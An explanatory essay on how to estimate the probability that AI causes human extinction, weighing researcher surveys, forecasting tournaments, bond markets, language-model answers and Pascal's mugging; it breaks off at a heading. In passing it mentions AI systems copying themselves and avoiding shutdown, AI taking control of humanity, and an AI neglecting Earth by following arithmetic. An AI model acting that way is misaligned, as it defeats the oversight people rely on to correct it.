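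When applied to AI, the formula pulls very high and very low estimates towards the middle. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 99.99%, an optimist at 0.01%, and a third person at 10%. Each person's argument may be flawed, and if it is, the risk is 20%.

| Risk according to the argument | With a 10% chance of a flaw | With a 50% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 92% | 60% |
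| 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% |

Allowing a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed raises the pessimist's estimate of the chance of survival 800-fold and the optimist's estimate of the risk 200-fold, but barely changes a moderate estimate. Roman Yampolskiy's risk estimate of 99.99% and a sceptic's estimate of one in 10,000 would therefore both require near-certainty that the reasoning contains no mistake.

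A 10% chance of a flaw is probably too low for arguments about superintelligence. Nobody can repeat the experiment, and experts who have studied the same arguments still disagree about whether they work. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the result depends heavily on the risk assumed when the argument fails, which is 20% in the example. That figure has to come from outside the argument. Reference classes are one possible source, but Freitas-Groff's would allow anything from one in 10,000 to one in six.

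## Surveys of AI researchers

Any single argument about superintelligence may be flawed, so an estimate of the risk that does not depend on one would be useful. Many people look for such an estimate in the opinions of AI researchers, who know the technology well and have reached their views by different routes. However, most researchers are not trained forecasters, and they have no past case of human extinction to learn from.

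### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offered to pay them for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

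Respondents had to imagine that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
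| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The one median of 10% makes the difference in answers look larger than it is. People tend to choose round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. As a result, the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%.

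The narrower question also had the higher median. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but naming a cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

The means are much higher than the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that on the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few high answers can produce this gap. If ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.4%. Without the 70% answer, the median is still 5%, but the mean falls to 9.3%. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right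 should use the mean, but the median better describes a typical researcher.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9% when dividing 100% among five possibilities, but 16.2% when giving a single number for extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because that question assumed that machines would surpass humans at everything. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

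About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Who answered and who did not

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

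Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this and other criticisms in the *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. An extreme assumption shows how much they could matter. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. If every person who looked and left would have answered 0%, that share would have been:

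58% × 85% ≈ 49%

The median would then have been slightly below 5%. Many of these people presumably left because they were busy, so objections to the questions probably had little effect.

Far more people never looked at the questions, so the questions can't have put them off, although some may have recognised Grace's name or the group's. In 2022 Grace tried several logos on the invitations, with no clear effect on the response rate. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

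The survey randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only about a quarter of them answered the one about the next 100 years. Some critics have misread this as respondents skipping the extinction questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

Critics also suspect that safety researchers were especially keen to take part and pushed the figures up. Grace thinks they probably were keener, but only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not create the result. It does not show how people who skipped the 15-minute survey because they found the subject silly would have answered.

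### What the researchers were worried about

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the response rate. All three direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who answers 5% may mostly be imagining people surviving under the control of machines. If only a quarter of that 5% is for extinction, the researcher's probability of extinction is 1.25%. Grace acknowledges the ambiguity and thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, partly because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. News reports that present the 5% as the chance that AI kills everyone therefore overstate what the researchers said.

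A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not the main concern. According to AI Impacts, that survey had a response rate of 4%. Its result is compatible with that of AI Impacts' own survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios.

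Many researchers also have not encountered the main arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Low estimates of the risk therefore often come from people who have never considered these arguments rather than people who have examined and rejected them. This doesn't prove that learning the arguments makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them.

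Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% chose a slower rate of progress when asked which rate would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and neither measures how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone might want to slow down because of unemployment or cyberattacks.

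### Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

Few people have practice telling a one in 1,000 chance from a one in a million chance. They rarely learn the difference from experience, because someone who confuses the two will usually see nothing happen in either case. A percentage scale makes the problem worse by encouraging people to answer in whole numbers between 0 and 100.

Mistakes also tend to push low estimates upwards, because a person who believes the risk is one in a million can overstate it by a great deal but understate it by almost nothing. If 95 people answer one in a million and five carelessly write 50%, the mean is 2.5%, which is 25,000 times what nearly everyone in the group believes. The median is still one in a million, which is a good reason to prefer it when respondents may be careless.

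The answer format can also change the median. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment with college graduates. In one version, the graduates first read examples of unlikely events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the ordinary wording. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

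Both formats influence people's answers. A percentage scale suggests that a sensible answer is at least 1%, while a comparison with lightning suggests that it is tiny. If changing the format can move people's answers that far, they probably had no definite probability in mind beforehand.

Grace doubts that this undermines the researchers' figures. Someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and the many respondents who answered 10% or more are very unlikely to have all meant something tiny. Those who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

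These are good replies to the charge of careless rounding, but they are weaker against Karger's result, because the graduates' percentages also seemed like sincere opinions until the format changed. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, so the effect on them may be much smaller. AI Impacts could test this by having half the respondents to its next survey answer in the "1 in X" format.

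### Groups that select themselves

People who work on the problem give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One person put extinction itself below 10% and considered disempowerment the larger danger.

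Self-selection could produce such figures without anyone learning anything. Suppose that 10% of all researchers put the risk at 50% and the other 90% put it at 2%. The mean is 6.8%. If the worried researchers are 20 times as likely to take up safety work, they will make up 69% of the people in that field, and the mean there will be:

(69% × 50%) + (31% × 2%) ≈ 35%

Nobody in this example has changed their mind. The meeting added further selection because the organisers chose whom to invite and the attendees chose whether to share their answers. One critic complained that the guests mostly came from one intellectual circle.

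The safety leaders could still be right. They have studied the question for longer than most, and some probably entered the field because they found the evidence convincing. But theologians also know far more about religion than most people, and few atheists would be swayed by a poll of theologians. Selection also works in the other direction. People who expect AI to kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it, so a survey of those who build it may understate the worry among people who understand the technology.

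An audience can be even more self-selected than a profession. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the event and put counterarguments to Soares.

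The median answer rose from between 40% and 60% when people arrived to between 60% and 80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers. Newcomers changed theirs the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

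These figures are not comparable with the researchers' 5%, even though the question was nearly the same. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excludes futures in which governments intervene. They also asked people to choose from seven ranges instead of entering a number. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a billion had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

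The rise after the talk is evidence that a speaker can change people's estimates in an hour, at least when they have just heard the arguments and know what answer the speaker hopes for. It is evidence that the risk is higher than they had thought only to the extent that the arguments were good, which one can judge only by examining them.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk published the answers of 241 language models to the general question from the 2023 survey. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

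Kauk concluded that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so their near-agreement is not the same as agreement among 241 experts. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include earlier surveys and arguments about those surveys. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models to answer controversial questions in particular ways, and different developers may make similar choices.

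A formula shows how much this matters. If *n* people or models make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, then averaging their answers is only as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models count as only about two independent judges. The same effect applies to people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. With a correlation of only 0.1, the survey's 2,778 researchers would count as about ten independent judges, and inviting another 20,000 would barely increase that number.

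More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, a pattern that is harder to explain as simple repetition. The higher estimates may reflect real information about systems like the models themselves, but the more capable models may also have absorbed more of what worried people write, or received different training. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers exclude published estimates from the training data. Until somebody does this, citing the models' 10% in support of the human surveys risks counting the same opinions twice. The problem could also grow, because people who ask a chatbot about the risk may repeat its answer online, where the next generation of models will learn it.

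### Opinion and frequency

The researchers' 5% is a degree of belief that can't be corrected against a record of past cases. AI Impacts obtained the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed a great deal over those years. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, but it is at least as likely that many respondents use 5% to mean "improbable, but I can't rule it out". In 2019, a different team asked a similar question of researchers who had also published at leading machine-learning conferences and got a median of 2%.

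Surveys of AI researchers measure the distribution of informed opinion. They are fairly strong evidence of what researchers believe, and they refute the claim that only people outside the field take the danger seriously. Using the median estimate as the probability of extinction would also require evidence that researchers' opinions match the actual risk, which no survey of opinions can provide. Superforecasters have at least shown that they can predict other events, and their median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was below 1%.

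## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Superforecasters earned their records on questions with answers that soon become clear, such as whether a government will fall within a year. Tournament organisers often grade these forecasts with the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters get their best scores by stating the probability they believe.

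Prizes for accurate forecasts don't reward honest estimates of extinction risk, because nobody would be left to award or collect a prize after an extinction. Forecasts would be scored only if humanity survived. In that case, someone who honestly put the risk at 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01, but could have gotten a perfect 0 by answering 0%.

Even if every forecaster were honest, humanity's survival to 2100 would reveal very little about whose forecasts were right. Suppose one group puts the risk by 2100 at 3%, another puts it at 0.38%, and humanity survives. The groups gave survival a 97% and a 99.62% chance respectively, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by 50.7% to 49.3%. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* makes the same point.

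### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed two substitutes for the missing outcome. One is to ask about early warning signs that will or won't appear within a few years. The other is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median answer, and pay more for closer predictions. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

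Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate the idea with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all answer 0, they win without doing any work, and none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect the same work to lead them to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

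To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to predict things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win money for accuracy, others for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of predictions, those rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

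That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. It is weaker evidence that the method works for AI extinction, because two teams forecasting oil prices or the weather have plenty of public data to converge on. Some people who have worked seriously on AI risk have arrived at 0.1%, and others at 25%. A forecaster who privately believes 20% but expects the other team to be sceptical will win by predicting a low number. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But if they all shared a bias, forecasts with that bias would score well.

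### What interest rates can reveal

Investors already bet enormous sums on the distant future, so some economists have looked for the risk in bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *g* is expected growth, *σ* measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while growth of 30% during an AI boom gives 31%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. If everyone expected a 5% chance of extinction each year, *ρ* would rise by about five percentage points, and the 3% rate would become about 8%.

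The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

The main weakness of this approach is that expecting either an economic boom or extinction would raise real interest rates, so a high rate would not show which one investors expected. Chow and colleagues also found almost no direct evidence that real interest rates respond to existential risk. The closest evidence they found was research on individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

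Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how American bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered the annual probability that investors assign to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, but "extreme" covers both extinction and an end to scarcity. The fall in yields could also mean that investors expected slower growth, that AI was shifting wealth to people who save more of it, or that government debt had become safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bond prices suggest that investors take AI seriously,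 but nobody can yet derive a probability of extinction from them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to ask forecasters directly was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and existential risk in general. They made their own forecasts, then debated in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

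| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap also appears in the forecasts for catastrophe, where the experts' median was nearly six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median, which is a rough method, suggests that the superforecasters thought about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and the experts about 25%. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would cause extinction.

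The superforecasters considered nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Astral Codex Ten suggested that AI may have ranked higher for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Sceptical participants answered that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. RAND later reached a similar conclusion, though that conclusion applies less to an AI that has already taken control.

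Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. If skill at predicting other people's answers reflects good judgement about the distant future, these lower figures deserve more weight. But the expert figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters' overall advantage on this measure also came entirely from predicting one another, as they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may simply know their friends' opinions.

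The debates hardly changed anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Many of the superforecasters he argued with that summer, before ChatGPT came out, thought recent progress in AI was hype. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts.

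### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
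| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the four rows gives the experts an advantage of about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent. All four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one.

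Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did better on some questions but lost that advantage on others, partly because they were too optimistic about green technology. For instance, they expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

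The most accurate quarter of participants on these questions were also not reliably more or less worried about long-term risk than the least accurate quarter. This undermines the most natural argument for adopting the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that people who predict the near future well should also be trusted about the far future. It also undermines the same argument for the experts' 3%. But thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship between accuracy and worry, and the next large batch will not resolve until 2030.

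The typical participant also did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A method that always predicts no change would also give extinction a probability of zero, and would score well as long as extinction did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still no better than extending the trend.

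The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which may be one reason they gave a lower risk of extinction than the experts did. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A large gap remained under the same assumption, so different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of it.

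### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute looked for the rest of the explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

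| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the opposing side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

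Basic probability explains why a strong crux is so hard to find for someone who starts very low. The probability of catastrophe can't be smaller than the probability of reaching it through one particular event:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(event) × P(catastrophe, given the event)

If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would raise that estimate to 10% after seeing some event, the sceptic must give the event a probability of no more than 1.2%. More generally, sceptics must consider any event that would greatly raise their estimate unlikely. If such an event did occur, they could quickly become far more worried than their current low estimates suggest.

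The two groups were also looking for different evidence. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. Sceptics gave little weight to theory and looked for new lethal technologies or AI systems that did harm in pursuit of power. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are closer to what the sceptics were looking for than anything available in 2023, although the models were not seeking power for its own sake. Near-term economic effects and most benchmark scores, which dominate public discussion of AI, would have done little to change either group's mind.

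Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement about the longer term:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they gave very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind, or many tasks to keep needing people.

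That difference of four centuries helps explain the most surprising result. When asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. The question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the 30% is not the sceptics' estimate for extinction. Still, people who seem optimistic in a survey about 2100 may think that AI will eventually go badly for humanity, and many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

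The groups also started from different views of history. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. One reader of the study argued that a long argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is not good enough. This is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the risk at 20%, since long arguments about the future have usually been wrong. However, the same forecasters had underestimated progress in AI, and expecting little change would produce both their good record and that mistake.

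A highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that the 11 members of each group did not form their judgments independently.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans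 at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. The smallest catastrophe that meets the definition would kill about 810 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. The AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament imply that roughly a quarter of catastrophes would end in extinction. Applying that share here would reduce the figures for 2100 to 0.5% and 2.5%. However, the share comes from different people answering in a different year, and it could easily be too high or too low.

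The table also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the danger to a fifth. Karger and colleagues had warned against this kind of inference with an example from the pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, because governments impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have fierce competition and weak regulation, which would add to the risk on their own. The panelists did attribute part of the difference to speed itself, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

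Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%. The main difficulty, as with Carlsmith's premises, is predicting whether a disaster on that scale would grow into something far worse or frighten governments into action. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

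### Which scenario 2026 resembles

The choice between 2% and 10% depends on how fast AI is progressing. The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about one measure of this, METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that experts had expected over eight months.

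An earlier forecast looks even more cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

Superforecasters have changed their views about AI's importance more than experts have. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Superforecasters used to doubt that AI would advance quickly while experts did not, but that difference has largely disappeared on this panel.

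In mathematics and software, 2026 looks much more like the rapid scenario than the slow one. An AI that solves a famous open problem is more than a capable assistant. The rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work by 2030, however, and neither a proof nor a programming test is evidence of that. Someone who gives the rapid scenario an 80% chance and the slow one 20%, ignoring anything in between, would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at:

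(80% × 10%) + (20% × 2%) = 8.4%

At even odds, the result is 6%. Evidence about the pace of AI can move the estimate only between 2% and 10%, unless it also changes how dangerous people think a given pace would be. The experts' 10% is a median opinion about a world none of them has seen, and nobody will be able to check it against the outcome in time for the answer to be useful.

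## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

Someone who distrusts every survey and tournament might put the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a million. This sounds small enough to ignore, but about eight billion people are alive:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected value theory, the most common theory of how to choose under uncertainty, ranks options by this average. It therefore treats a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people as being as bad as the certain deaths of 8,000. The 8,000 is an average, not a prediction, because either everyone dies or nobody does.

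### The last one per cent

Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. In Thorstad's retelling in *High Risk, Low Reward*, survivors of the first war could and probably would rebuild civilisation. If only living people count, the second war is about 1% worse, since it kills 8 billion people instead of 7.92 billion. Parfit thought it was far worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

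Bostrom has likewise argued that extinction matters so much because of the number of people who could live in the future. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years:

8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives

On this count, killing the last 80 million people does over 12,000 times as much harm as killing the first 7.92 billion. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of about 100 million lives instead of 8,000. Whether an AI catastrophe would leave a few thousand survivors also becomes enormously important, because RAND's Vermeer thinks that many could revive the species.

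The larger figure assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives that ever exist. Many people reject this view. If an act is bad only when it is bad for somebody, people who are never born lose nothing, and the stakes are close to eight billion lives, which is still a strong reason to prevent extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to absurd results once the stakes can grow without limit. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is far larger still.

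The threat is almost certainly a lie, but it can be described briefly. In common formal versions of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. A few more symbols can multiply the number of victims by far more than they reduce the probability. The expected harm therefore grows as the threats become less likely, and the most far-fetched threats dominate every decision.

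Yudkowsky would refuse to pay but admitted he couldn't satisfactorily explain why. He worried that an AI that strictly followed the arithmetic would neglect the fate of the Earth for the sake of tiny differences between absurd possibilities. One reader objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. If that makes the probabilities even slightly unequal, then with enough victims the difference in expected deaths will still be large.

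Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion:

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

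### Making large claims less probable

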